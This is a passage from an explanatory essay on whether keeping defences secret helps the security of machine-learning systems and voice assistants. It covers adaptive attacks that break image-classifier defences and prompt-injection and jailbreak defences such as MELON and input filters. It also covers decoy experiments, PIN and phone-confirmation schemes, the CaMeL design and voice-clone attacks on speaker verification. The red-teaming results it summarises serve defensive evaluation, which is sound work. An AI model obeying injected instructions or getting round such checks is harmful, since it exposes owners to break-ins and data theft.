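- **Steps without a usable gradient.** Some defences process the picture in a way that has no useful slope, as rounding does. The researchers ran the real step but calculated the gradient as if a smoother, similar step had taken its place.
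- **Randomness.** If the defence changes the picture at random, a single gradient is misleading. The researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- **Very long calculations.** Some defences pass the picture through so many repeated steps that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The researchers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables, for which the gradient behaved normally.

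Under these attacks, six of the seven defences, used on their own, left the classifier less than 10% accurate. The seventh kept it 55% accurate, but on a much easier task. The other two defences did not mask the gradient. One of them, which trained the classifier to label attack pictures correctly, kept it 47% accurate and worked as well as its designers claimed.

The seven masking defences were not secret. Their designers assumed an attacker who knew everything about them, but tested them with attacks that did not use that knowledge properly.

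Researchers responded by testing against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences and got past every one. The designers had often tested with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried and used only well-known tools, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen.

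Biggio and Roli describe a test with a perfectly informed attacker as a worst case, which puts an upper limit on the damage. The thirteen defences show that this limit is reliable only if the testers are good. A buyer who hears that a product passed a test by informed attackers should ask who the testers were, how long they had, and how they changed their attacks after the first ones failed.

### Signs that a defence only hides a weakness

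*Obfuscated Gradients* also lists five results that suggest a defence has blocked the attacker's search without removing the weakness. Each should be impossible, or nearly so, if the attacks are working properly.

| Test result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| An attack that makes one large change beats one that improves the input in many small steps. | The step-by-step attack is the stronger method, so it has probably got stuck. |
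| Attackers with black-box access do better than attackers with white-box access. | White-box attackers can also send inputs and read outputs, so they should never do worse. |
| An attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the input. | Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture or recording. |
| Random guessing finds inputs that fool the model, but the gradient-based attack does not. | The weak points exist, and the gradient is failing to lead to them. |
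| Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful. | An attacker who may make large changes can still make small ones. |

A speech company can look for the same signs in tests with altered recordings. For example, if its informed testers do worse than its uninformed ones, the informed testers probably need more time or a different method.

The absence of these signs proves little. The researchers who drew up the list warned that it might not cover every case, but others began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. Under a standard attack, one version of it raised a classifier's accuracy from 65.4% to 70.3%. When the attack averaged the gradient over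 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 62.7%, slightly below the 65.4% measured without the noise.

### Defences for language models

Companies that protect language models have repeated some of these mistakes. Many test a new defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but an attacker who encounters the defence will try attacks that are not on the list.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to do what its maker has forbidden. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

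The result was similar for several different kinds of defence. Two worded the prompt to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Known attacks had succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four separate filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

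The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time. Testing only with automated attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that people would find. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell human testers the details of every defence.

These attackers had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take. The automated attacks on the filters also had access to the filter's confidence score, which a company can withhold. But the human participants succeeded even with limited information and feedback. The models are now at least a year old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current assistants.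 The large gap between results from fixed lists of attacks and from adaptive attacks is more likely to persist, because it comes from how designers test.

MELON, one of the 12 defences, provides something close to the comparison of informed and uninformed testers. It runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless dummy request that the attacker is not supposed to know. If the model tries to use the same tools both times, the instruction to use them probably came from the attacker's material and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

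An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. Hiding the design therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, and a company using MELON could have counted on stopping only one attack in twenty. Changing the wording of the dummy request would probably not have helped, because the informed attack exploited the kind of check MELON makes rather than its exact wording.

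### The cost of revealing that a defence exists

Papernot argued that keeping a model secret adds little security, partly because attackers can prepare their attacks on a copy. Researchers dispute how well this works for speech. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured the value of keeping a much smaller secret, whether a model has a defence at all.

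They ran nine transfer attacks on image classifiers, using 18 models as the attacker's stand-ins and 163 as targets. Some models had a defence, such as training on attack pictures, and others had none. On average, attacks worked better when the stand-in matched the target. Against defended models that classify small pictures, one attack added 3.4 percentage points to the error rate when prepared on an undefended model and 17.2 points when prepared on a defended one. Earlier tests used only undefended stand-ins, so they made defended models look safer than they were.

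Since attackers gain by matching the defender's choice, the defender may gain by hiding it. Fenaux and colleagues modeled this as a game in which each side picks a defended or an undefended model. The table gives the percentage of pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that the target gets wrong under one attack. The attacker wants this percentage to be high and the defender wants it to be low.

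| | Defender uses an undefended model | Defender uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker prepares on an undefended model | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Attacker prepares on a defended model | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender always uses the defended model, the attacker will prepare on a defended one and cause 36.41% errors. The defender can do slightly better by sometimes using the undefended model, which the attacker is then badly prepared for. Let q be the share of the time that the defender does this. The attacker's two options then produce these error rates:

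undefended stand-in: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

defended stand-in: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

The attacker will choose whichever is higher, so the defender should make the higher one as low as possible. As q rises from zero, the defended stand-in gets slightly worse for the attacker and the undefended one gets much better, and the best point for the defender is where they are equal:

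30.01 + 28.15q = 36.41 − 1.57q

29.72q = 6.40

q ≈ 0.2153

The defender should therefore leave the model undefended 21.53% of the time, which gives an error rate of 36.07%. For the game in which the defender must reveal its choice, Fenaux and colleagues assume that it has to pick one model and stick to it. Its best choice is then the defended model, with an error rate of 36.41%, so disclosure raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

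Fenaux and colleagues solved this game for all nine attacks on two collections of pictures. Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When they let the attacker choose the best of the nine attacks, the defender's loss from disclosure was 0.18 points for ImageNet and zero for the collection of smaller pictures.

Revealing the secret does so little harm because an attacker can easily do without it. In the ImageNet game, an attacker who assumes that the model has a defence causes an error rate between 34.84% and 36.41%, whatever the defender does. Revealing how a defence works could do much more harm, as it did for MELON, but Fenaux and colleagues did not test this.

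### Publishing the rule and hiding the draw

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can damage security. But the loss of 0.34 points comes from their assumption that an open defender cannot choose at random. Suppose instead that a company announces that it will send 21.53% of pictures to the undefended model, makes a new random draw for each picture, and keeps the result of each draw secret. The attacker can then calculate:

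undefended stand-in: 30.01 + 28.15 × 0.2153 ≈ 36.07

defended stand-in: 36.41 − 1.57 × 0.2153 ≈ 36.07

Knowing the rule doesn't help, because both options give the attacker the same 36.07% that the defender had when the rule was secret.

This is true of every zero-sum game, meaning one in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Write a(i, j) for the attacker's success when attack i meets defence j, and q(j) for how often the defender uses defence j. The defender chooses the mixture that achieves

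min over q of [ max over i of Σ q(j) × a(i, j) ]

where the sum runs over all the defences. The inner part, "max over i", already assumes that the attacker knows the mixture and picks the best reply to it. Publishing the mixture therefore can't make the result any worse. And by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, an attacker who plays well can do just as well when the mixture is secret, so the defender gains nothing against such an attacker by hiding it. In the ImageNet game, the attacker would do this by preparing on an undefended model 5.28% of the time.

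The draw itself has to stay secret. If the attacker could find out which model would process each picture, the attacker could match it every time, and the error rate would be

0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 ≈ 41.09

That is about five points worse than with a secret draw, and worse than using the defended model all the time. The draw therefore acts as a key, since it is separate for each picture and takes no effort to replace. It is unusually easy to guess, because anyone who always guesses the defended model will be right 78% of the time, but the figure of 36.07% already accounts for such guesses.

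Three things could stop this from working for a real company. If the company draws a model once a month instead of for each request, customers can work out from the answers which model is in use. Differences in accuracy may also reveal the model, since the undefended ones were about four percentage points more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Finally, the game allows one attempt per picture, but a real attacker could keep resending the same picture to get new draws unless the company limits repeats.

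### Decoys and human attackers

Information never hurts the attacker in these games, but it sometimes hurts human attackers. The clearest evidence comes from the Tularosa Study, a 2017 experiment with decoys, which are fake computers that a company adds to its network to mislead intruders.

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 professional security testers. Each tester spent a day attacking a separate copy of a network with 50 real machines. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but could not be taken over. The researchers told some testers with decoys and some without, "There may be deception on the network." The table gives the averages per tester for two measures. EternalBlue was a well-known attack on Windows that worked on several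 of the real machines.

| Group | Successful attacks the tester reported | Detected EternalBlue attempts on real machines |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, warning | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The decoys protected the real machines and seem to have worked better when testers had received a warning. Warned testers aimed one common attack tool at an average of 3.42 decoys, compared with 1.7 for unwarned testers. According to Ferguson-Walter, 53% of testers with neither decoys nor a warning tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 25% of those with both.

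It is harder to explain why warned testers first touched a decoy after about 12 minutes and the others after about 21. The warning may have made the decoys worse at delaying people, or it may have sent people looking for the trick. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues favour the second explanation, and one warned tester wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." Either way, a defender watching the decoys would have detected the warned testers sooner.

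The researchers compared the groups on many measures, and some differences were too small to rule out chance. The testers had only a day, faced no live defenders and risked nothing if they were noticed, so real intruders might be more careful. A later dissertation on the network traffic, *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, supports the main finding and suggests the effect lasts.

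A single vague sentence does not give a tester the knowledge of an informed attacker. The earlier trial that Ferguson-Walter describes came closer to testing informed attackers. A team of three experts attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, they knew nothing about the decoys and aimed 83% of their attacks at them, although decoys made up 19% of the machines. The second time, they knew there were decoys but still could not pick them out. The third time, the researchers told them there were decoys when there were none, and the experts confidently identified some real machines as fakes. Before the fourth attack, they received the decoy system's user guide. They then avoided setting off alerts, but only by using older and slower methods.

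The trial had only three people and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests what an owner can safely reveal. The attackers were not helped by knowing that decoys existed, but they were helped by knowing exactly what triggered an alert. The researchers never told them which machines were fake. A list of the fake machines works much like a key because it is different for every network and the owner can change it.

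The Tularosa Study also shows the value of testing without the defence. If a speaker company compares only informed and uninformed testers, it learns how much keeping the secret helps, but not whether the defence itself has any effect. To find that out, it needs a third group to attack the same speaker with the defence switched off.

### A door lock with invented numbers

Once a company has both success rates, it can work out the risk for any mixture of attackers. If a share k of the attempts comes from people who know the secret, then

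overall success = k × informed success + (1 − k) × uninformed success

Suppose that a speaker's maker hides how its filter recognises disguised commands. In its tests, uninformed attackers open the door 5% of the time and informed attackers 40% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If 10% of attackers know the secret, the overall success rate is

0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 5% = 8.5%

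If someone then publishes the secret and the share rises to 80%, the rate becomes

0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 5% = 33%

The speaker has not changed, but an attacker is now almost four times as likely to get in. The maker also has little control over k and may not know its value. Informed attackers probably try more often because they expect to succeed, so even if few people know the secret, they could make a large share of the attempts.

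Now suppose the maker adds a confirmation step, such as a request the owner must approve on a phone, and it stops 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whether or not the attacker knows the secret.

| Attackers who know the secret | Success without confirmation | Success with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.425% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.65% |
| 100% | 40% | 2% |

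The 95% figure also has to come from testers who know the secret. If informed attackers can also bypass half of the confirmations, the success rate when 80% of attackers are informed is about 16%, not 1.65%.

If the figure does hold for both groups, the confirmation step protects the door better than the secret would even if no attacker learned it. Attackers who know the secret but face the confirmation step succeed 2% of the time, compared with 5% for attackers who don't know the secret and face no confirmation.

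## Putting stronger mechanisms behind the secret

The confirmation step in the door-lock example is one of several mechanisms that can still work once the design is public. These mechanisms differ in how much they depend on recognising an attack. A speaker with no unlock command will not open the door for a laser, a cloned voice or a burglar shouting through the letterbox, so it doesn't need to distinguish any of them from the owner. An input filter does need to make that distinction, and it could fail with each new kind of attack. It makes sense to start with the mechanisms that depend least on recognising attacks and add the others on top.

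### Limiting what a voice can do

The simplest limit is to leave a command out. Chacksfield, in *Someone is tricking voice assistants with white noise and secret commands*, reports that when early research on hidden commands appeared, Apple pointed out that it had designed the HomePod speaker to prevent commands from doing things like unlocking doors. Google set similar limits when it connected its Gemini phone app to people's homes. According to 9to5Google, Gemini could switch lights on and off from a locked phone, but it opened the separate Google Home app for locks and cameras. Android Authority noted that the connection could not unlock a door.

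Knowing the recogniser's weights does not help an attacker here. They would still need the owner's account or phone, or have to break in by force. Testers have no success rate to measure, but they should check that no other command has the same effect. Apple lets owners set up scenes, in which a phrase such as "I'm home" operates several accessories at once. If one of them is a lock, the limit has to cover the scene too.

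Owners sometimes remove the limit themselves. In *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* (2025), a post on Apple's support forum, a frustrated HomePod owner asks about using "dummy switches" to open the garage by voice. Presumably, the assistant would operate what looks like an ordinary switch, which would then trigger the door, so any rule for garage doors would no longer apply.

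A limit can also apply only to the riskier of two opposite actions. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for makers of devices that work with Google Assistant, lets a plain "yes" confirm locking a door but requires a PIN to unlock it, because unlocking a door by mistake may let in a burglar, while locking it by mistake is only a nuisance. Makers can also vary the rule with the situation, for instance by asking for confirmation only when the owner's electronic key fob is not near the door.

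Users should check these limits again after every upgrade. Amazon's *Set Up Lock Screen Security with Alexa* describes a setting for earbuds and smart glasses that blocks answers about the owner's account, contacts, shopping, location and smart home while the phone is locked. The setting is not available with Alexa+, so customers who upgrade lose it. Google is replacing Assistant on its speakers with Gemini for Home, and Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* warns that a household cannot switch back. Anyone with a voice-controlled lock should test the unlock command immediately after switching, using the right PIN, a wrong PIN and no PIN.

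### Confirming on a second device

If leaving the command out is too strict, the maker can accept the request by voice but require approval by another means. Apple, for example, requires the owner to unlock the device before using Siri to unlock a door (*Control your home with Siri*). An attacker who sends a perfect command by ultrasound, in a perfect copy of the owner's voice, would still need the device to be unlocked.

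An informed attacker must either steal the phone and get past its lock or get the owner to approve the request by mistake. The second is easier if the owner sees such requests often and taps without reading. The prompt should therefore name the door and the device that heard the command.

Requiring the phone to be unlocked is weaker than requiring the owner to approve a particular command. If the owner has just put an unlocked phone on the table, the condition is already met, so someone else could give the command. An approval button that appears after the command avoids this problem.

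Another version sends a one-time code to the phone. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, updated in July 2026, allows this for unlocking a car through Alexa. An eavesdropper can't reuse the code. But it may arrive as a text message, and Yan and colleagues got phones to read such messages aloud in their experiments with vibrating tables. If the assistant will read a code to anyone who asks, the phone is no longer a separate channel, so a maker that relies on codes should stop the assistant from reading them aloud.

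The number of attacks a confirmation step stops depends on the owners as well as the software, so informed testers need to try it with real owners.

Stronger mechanisms are less convenient, and people complain about it. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, ElPell describes opening a garage by talking to a watch while riding a bike, until Gemini replaced the older assistant and wouldn't open it. The HomePod owner who asked about dummy switches was annoyed at having to unlock an iPhone every time. Such irritation may push owners towards workarounds that are worse than a well-designed PIN.

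A notification is much less trouble. Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests* explains that the owner gets one whenever a HomePod carries out a personal request, unless they have turned notifications off. The notification arrives too late to stop the request, but the owner at least learns that someone made it.

### Checking permission outside the model

A PIN rule in a system prompt is only as reliable as the model that applies it, so ordinary software should decide whether to open a door.

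Google's guide shows how this works for Assistant. When someone asks to unlock the door, Assistant sends the request to the lock maker's server, which refuses and replies that it needs a PIN. Assistant asks the person for the PIN and sends the request again with the answer. The server checks the answer against the correct PIN, which Assistant doesn't need to store, and either unlocks the door or refuses again.

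Makers must build this in to get Google's certification. The PIN is compulsory for:

- unlocking a lock;
- opening or closing a door, garage, gate or window;
- disarming an alarm;
- switching a security camera on or off;
- restarting, updating or changing the settings of a router.

Lights do not need a PIN. Scenes are not on the list of things that must have one, so a manufacturer that offers a scene that opens the door should add a PIN itself.

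Google's guide lets the lock's server report too many failed attempts but leaves any limit to the maker. A maker could repeat the mistake of the August lock, which allowed unlimited guesses. Amazon is stricter about cars. If the manufacturer manages the PIN, three wrong attempts in a row disable it until the owner sets a new one, and the owner should get a reminder to change it every 60 days. For doors, the four-digit PIN was still the rule on Alexa at the start of 2026, judging by the lock maker Solity's (2026) customer instructions.

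An attacker who comes back after each reset makes slow progress. After 100 rounds of three guesses, the chance of getting in is about 3%, and by then the owner should have noticed. The drawback of the lockout is that anyone within earshot of the speaker can turn off voice unlocking by saying three wrong numbers. This is a minor annoyance for a front door, which the owner can open in other ways, but it would be more serious for a disabled person who depends on the voice command.

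### Separating instructions from data

A PIN can protect a few dangerous actions, but an assistant that reads email, searches the web and sends messages has dozens of tools, and users wouldn't put up with saying a PIN for each one. These assistants are also exposed to prompt injection because they process text written by strangers.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, deals with this by dividing the work between two language models. For example, a user might ask, "Send Kim the restaurant address from Anuj's last message."

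1. A privileged model sees the request but not the message. It writes a short program: find Anuj's last message, extract the address, send it to Kim.
2. A quarantined model reads the message and returns the address. It has no tools, so if the message also contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model has no means of doing so.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every use of a tool.

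The third step is necessary because an attacker may still be able to corrupt the data. Suppose the program has to look up the recipient's address in the message as well, and the attacker has planted a false one. The order of the steps is unchanged, but the text would go to the wrong person. In simplified form, the interpreter allows a tool to use a value v only if

sources(v) ⊆ permitted sources for that use

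so a rule that recipients must come from the owner's contacts would block an address taken from a stranger's message. An attacker may know this rule and the entire design. They still have to find something harmful that the rules permit.

The usual test is AgentDojo, a collection of office-style tasks for AI agents in which some material contains planted instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. CaMeL's designers report that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to teams of agents, where an instruction planted in a database could otherwise pass from the agent that reads it to the one in charge. Each agent still treats what its tools return as untrusted. The paper describes CaMeL as substantially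 more secure than three simpler defences: giving the agent fewer tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after it. It calls the loss of usefulness modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

That is probably the best result any defence against prompt injection has achieved without recognising the injection, but CaMeL still has gaps. The privileged model makes its plan before the data is read, so it can handle "send Kim the address" but not "do whatever my landlord's email asks". Somebody also has to write the rules, and if they require the owner's approval too often, the owner will get into the habit of saying yes. CaMeL also controls only what the assistant does, not whether its answers are true. A tampered recording could still make the quarantined model return a false summary, which the assistant would read out.

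CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, and on a smart speaker the request is whatever the microphone picks up. A command sent by laser would go straight to the privileged model as if the owner had spoken it. If an audio-language model receives the owner's voice and the television in the same audio stream, something has to separate them before CaMeL can treat one as instructions and the other as data. CaMeL protects the assistant from the contents of messages, files and web pages, but it does not establish who is speaking.

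### Recognising the owner's voice

Speaker verification tries to do that. During set-up the owner says a few phrases, and a neural network turns them into a list of numbers, a, often called a voiceprint. When someone speaks later, the network produces another list, b, and the software compares the two. A common measure is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. If the similarity is above a threshold, the system accepts the speaker. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also refuses the owner more often, for instance when the owner has a cold.

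Each person has a separate voiceprint, but an attacker can use voice-cloning software to produce speech with a similar one, without stealing the original. An attacker with a copy of the network can also score hundreds of cloned versions at home and play only the best. A higher threshold may reject the owner's hoarse voice before it rejects a good clone.

Banks have the longest experience with voice authentication. HSBC UK (2021) said that its Voice ID system, used by about 2.8 million customers, had stopped almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year and that attempted fraud had halved. The £249 million is the bank's own figure, excludes attempts that succeeded, and predates cheap, convincing voice clones. HSBC's *Voice ID*, an undated page for customers, claims that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice", which is no longer safe to tell anyone. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI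 Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections* quotes OpenAI's chief executive telling a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that accepting a voiceprint as authentication was "a crazy thing to still be doing".

Altman gave no error rates, and the statistics on actual fraud are rough. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) reports that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024 and that voice fraud in banking grew by roughly another 30% in 2025. Goldstein runs a company that sells fraud detection. The figures also don't show how often a clone got past a voiceprint check, because many of these calls are aimed at people. In the best-known case, which the paper also describes, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a call from a fake chief financial officer, with no voiceprint involved.

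The industry has reacted in different ways. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives 20 May 2026 as the end of support for Voice ID, Amazon's service for recognising callers. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a consultant, Simon Marchand, who blames a lack of investment and expertise. Amazon sent its customers to Pindrop, which also sells voice authentication, so the closure does not necessarily mean that cloning has defeated the technology. The same article reports that a Massachusetts credit union with nearly 200,000 members was introducing a system that lets them access their accounts using only their voice.

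Other banks have stopped relying on the voice alone. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks combining voice with other checks, such as a PIN or a security question, and using software to detect fakes. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, October 2026) reported that three vendors, including Pindrop, had added checks that continue throughout a call, which gives the software more speech to analyze than a single phrase at the start.

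Adding a PIN helps a great deal if the attacker has to guess it. If a voice clone passes 80% of the time and a guessed PIN 0.03% of the time, both succeed in about one attempt in 4,000. In a home, however, the owner says the PIN aloud to the speaker. A hidden recorder would capture both the PIN and a voice sample, and the attacker's chance would go back up to 80%. Approval on a phone avoids this because the owner doesn't say it aloud.

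Voice checks also fail for some legitimate customers. The UK Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN 6253088* concerns a man who could not use voice recognition with his bank, Halifax, and had not been told why. The ombudsman accepted that the technology does not suit everyone and that a bank may decline to discuss its security systems. Halifax must identify such customers another way, and an attacker can ask to use that method too, so the account is only as safe as the easier of the two checks.

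Many homes may not have voice recognition turned on. *Shouting Through Letterboxes* (McCarthy, Gaster and Legg) surveyed 40 people and found that 55% had not trained their assistant to recognise their voice. The sample was small, and it included cybersecurity students, so the share among ordinary owners could well be higher. Some makers let the household decide. With Gemini for Home, for example, whoever manages the home can restrict camera history searches to recognised voices or leave them open to guests and children.

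### Telling a live speaker from a recording

Liveness detection checks whether a living person is producing the sound at that moment. The software may look for traces of a loudspeaker or for small irregularities that speech synthesis leaves behind. It can also have the speaker say a random phrase, as in telephone banking.

The best published results look perfect. Biometric Update reports that Veridas, a Spanish company, had its voice detector tested by the laboratory iBeta against an international standard. To pass at level 1, the most basic, the product had to block every attack presented, and it did. But if none of n attacks succeeds, the true success rate of such attacks could still plausibly be as high as about

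3 / n

or 1% after 300 attempts. And the estimate covers only attacks like those in the test. For a synthesiser that came out the following month, a perfect score gives no upper limit at all.

Goldstein and Sattar write that many synthetic-speech detectors do well in the laboratory but lose accuracy on real telephone calls, where noise, compression and distortion can hide the traces they look for. They add that the training data often lacks variety and that developers are still working on handling different synthesis techniques. Criminals also use AI to test recordings against existing detectors. Goldstein and Sattar are in the business of selling such tools, so their doubts carry some weight. They give no error rates, so a buyer should ask the vendor for results on synthesisers that were not in the detector's training data, recorded over the buyer's own phone lines.

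Even a good detector produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. By one cited count, about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. Suppose one in 750 really is fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of these calls but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. In 750,000 calls, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 fraudulent ones and also flag 7,490 genuine ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be right. A bank can't hang up on everyone who is flagged, but it can ask them for another form of proof. This is a sensible use for a detector and probably explains why banks treat it as one layer among several.

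Goldstein and Sattar also mention watermarks, inaudible marks that companies add to the speech their tools generate to show that it is synthetic. They suggest that a missing mark could also be a warning sign, but this seems wrong, because a real person's voice has no watermark either. An attacker would use a tool that doesn't add a watermark.

### Filtering what comes in

Input filters come last because they depend entirely on recognising an attack. A filter may examine the sound, the transcript or text the assistant has fetched. Microphone filters can catch some ultrasonic commands. But the best detector in the AudioHijack tests did much worse once attackers adapted to it, as did most of the text filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

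A content filter is no use against someone shouting "unlock the front door" through the letterbox, because the owner would say exactly the same words.

False alarms can also be disruptive in a home even at a low rate. A filter that wrongly blocks 4% of normal requests would interrupt a family that makes 20 requests a day about five or six times a week, and few families would leave it on. A maker can instead let the filter trigger a further check, such as approval on the phone, or only record the suspicious sound for later. A false alarm then delays the owner by a few seconds, and an attack that the filter misses still has to get past the PIN.

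### Play music, read messages, unlock a door

How much protection a command needs depends mostly on what happens if the wrong person gives it.

| Command | If the wrong person succeeds | Mechanisms that fit | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play music | The household hears an unwanted song. | A limit on volume, and no purchases without confirmation | Almost none |
| Read messages | A stranger learns private information, perhaps including one-time codes. | Voice recognition, a notification afterwards, no reading of codes, and separation of instructions from data | An occasional refusal, and codes have to be read on the phone |
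| Unlock a door | A burglar gets in. | Off until the owner enables it, then approval on a phone or a PIN that the lock's server checks, with three attempts | A few seconds each time |

Messages are awkward to protect because asking for approval on the phone would defeat the purpose. An owner who has to pick up the phone might as well read the message there. Apple's *Make personal content requests on HomePod* lists reading messages among the requests that Apple ties to voice recognition, which is a reasonable compromise for most households even though a good voice clone may get past it. Someone with a violent former partner should probably turn the feature off, because that person may have hours of recordings of their voice. A design like CaMeL would help most with messages, since they are the only one of the three cases in which the assistant routinely takes in text written by outsiders.

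For the door, voice recognition and liveness detection are useful extras, but the maker should assume that both will fail. The choice between a spoken PIN and approval on a phone depends on who is likely to be listening. A PIN may be enough for a couple who rarely have visitors. In a house with lodgers, cleaners or frequent guests, someone will eventually overhear it, so approval on the phone is worth the extra trouble.

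## Deciding whom to tell

A maker that backs up its secret with a confirmation step can share the secret with more people, because a leak does less harm. In the door-lock example, a complete leak raises an attacker's chance of success by 35 percentage points without the confirmation step and by less than two with it.

The maker can also give different audiences different information, based on what each will use and what would happen if someone passed it on. The table shows an example for a speaker that opens doors.

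| Audience | What they need to know | What they may find that the maker misses | Cost of a leak from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testers | Everything except customers' keys | Weaknesses that the designers overlooked or that appear only when parts are combined | High, since they know every design secret |
| Outside auditors | The same, for the parts they examine | Wrong assumptions that everyone at the company shares | High, but lower if they work on the maker's computers and take no files away |
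| Researchers who report flaws | Where to report, what tests the maker allows and when they may publish | Attacks that nobody at the company thought of, such as lasers | Low for what the maker told them, but high for an unfixed flaw they found themselves |
| Customers | Which commands are risky, how to restrict them and how long updates will last | Odd events in real homes, such as a door that unlocks at night | Almost none, since an attacker can buy a speaker and read the same leaflet |
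| Regulators | The risk assessment, the design documents and any attack in progress | The same flaw in several makers' products | High while a reported flaw is unfixed |
| The public | What the speaker protects against, what it doesn't, and past flaws | False claims, and mistakes that other makers can avoid | None, because the information is already out |

### The argument for telling more people

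Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, grant that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out what they are dealing with. But they object to relying on secrecy because it can make the maker falsely confident, and they argue that decades of experience show that secrecy indirectly weakens designs.

The second objection is that if a speaker company discourages outsiders from looking for flaws, it will hear about fewer of them. It may then repeat the ones it missed in its next model, and its competitors can't learn from them either. The longer version of the paper adds that the vulnerability is the flaw, not the particular attack someone found, so suppressing a description of the attack leaves the flaw for the next person to find.

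Their main example is anonymisation. Companies used to publish data about their users with the names removed, and some treated this as safe for any purpose. Researchers then identified people in data from AOL and Netflix. Organisations now seem less willing to publish such data, and other researchers developed differential privacy, a precise way to reason about how much a published statistic reveals about any one person. Public attacks did correct a widespread mistake in this case, but the companies had released the data themselves, so it is weaker evidence about a recogniser that stays on its maker's servers.

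One of the three parallels Hall and colleagues draw between security and AI is that both deal with systems too complex to describe completely. Security engineers respond by writing down which threats a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which threats it does not address. AI researchers have worked harder on specifying the threats a system should withstand than on specifying those it does not address. A smart speaker's manufacturer might state that "the PIN does not protect you from a guest who has overheard it", which is probably more useful to a buyer than another claim of strong security.

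Another parallel is the "many eyes" argument that flaws are easier to find and fix when many people can look for them and have a reason to. Companies now pay for reports of flaws that they might once have answered with legal threats. The longer version cites Schneier's caveat that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix it promptly.

The last parallel is public trust. Most owners could not judge a recogniser's design even if the maker published it, and some people cannot avoid the product, such as a tenant whose landlord has fitted a voice-controlled lock. They have to rely on experts, tests and certificates, so the experts need enough information to assess the product.

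Hall and colleagues also explain how AI differs from conventional software. A conventional program can usually be separated from the private data it handles, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, and publishing that data may expose the people in it or get the developer sued. Even releasing part of the weights may reveal some of that data. Protecting the data can also make the model perform worse, and they think this trade-off is harder to manage than the usual security trade-off between privacy and efficiency.

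### Withholding filters and thresholds

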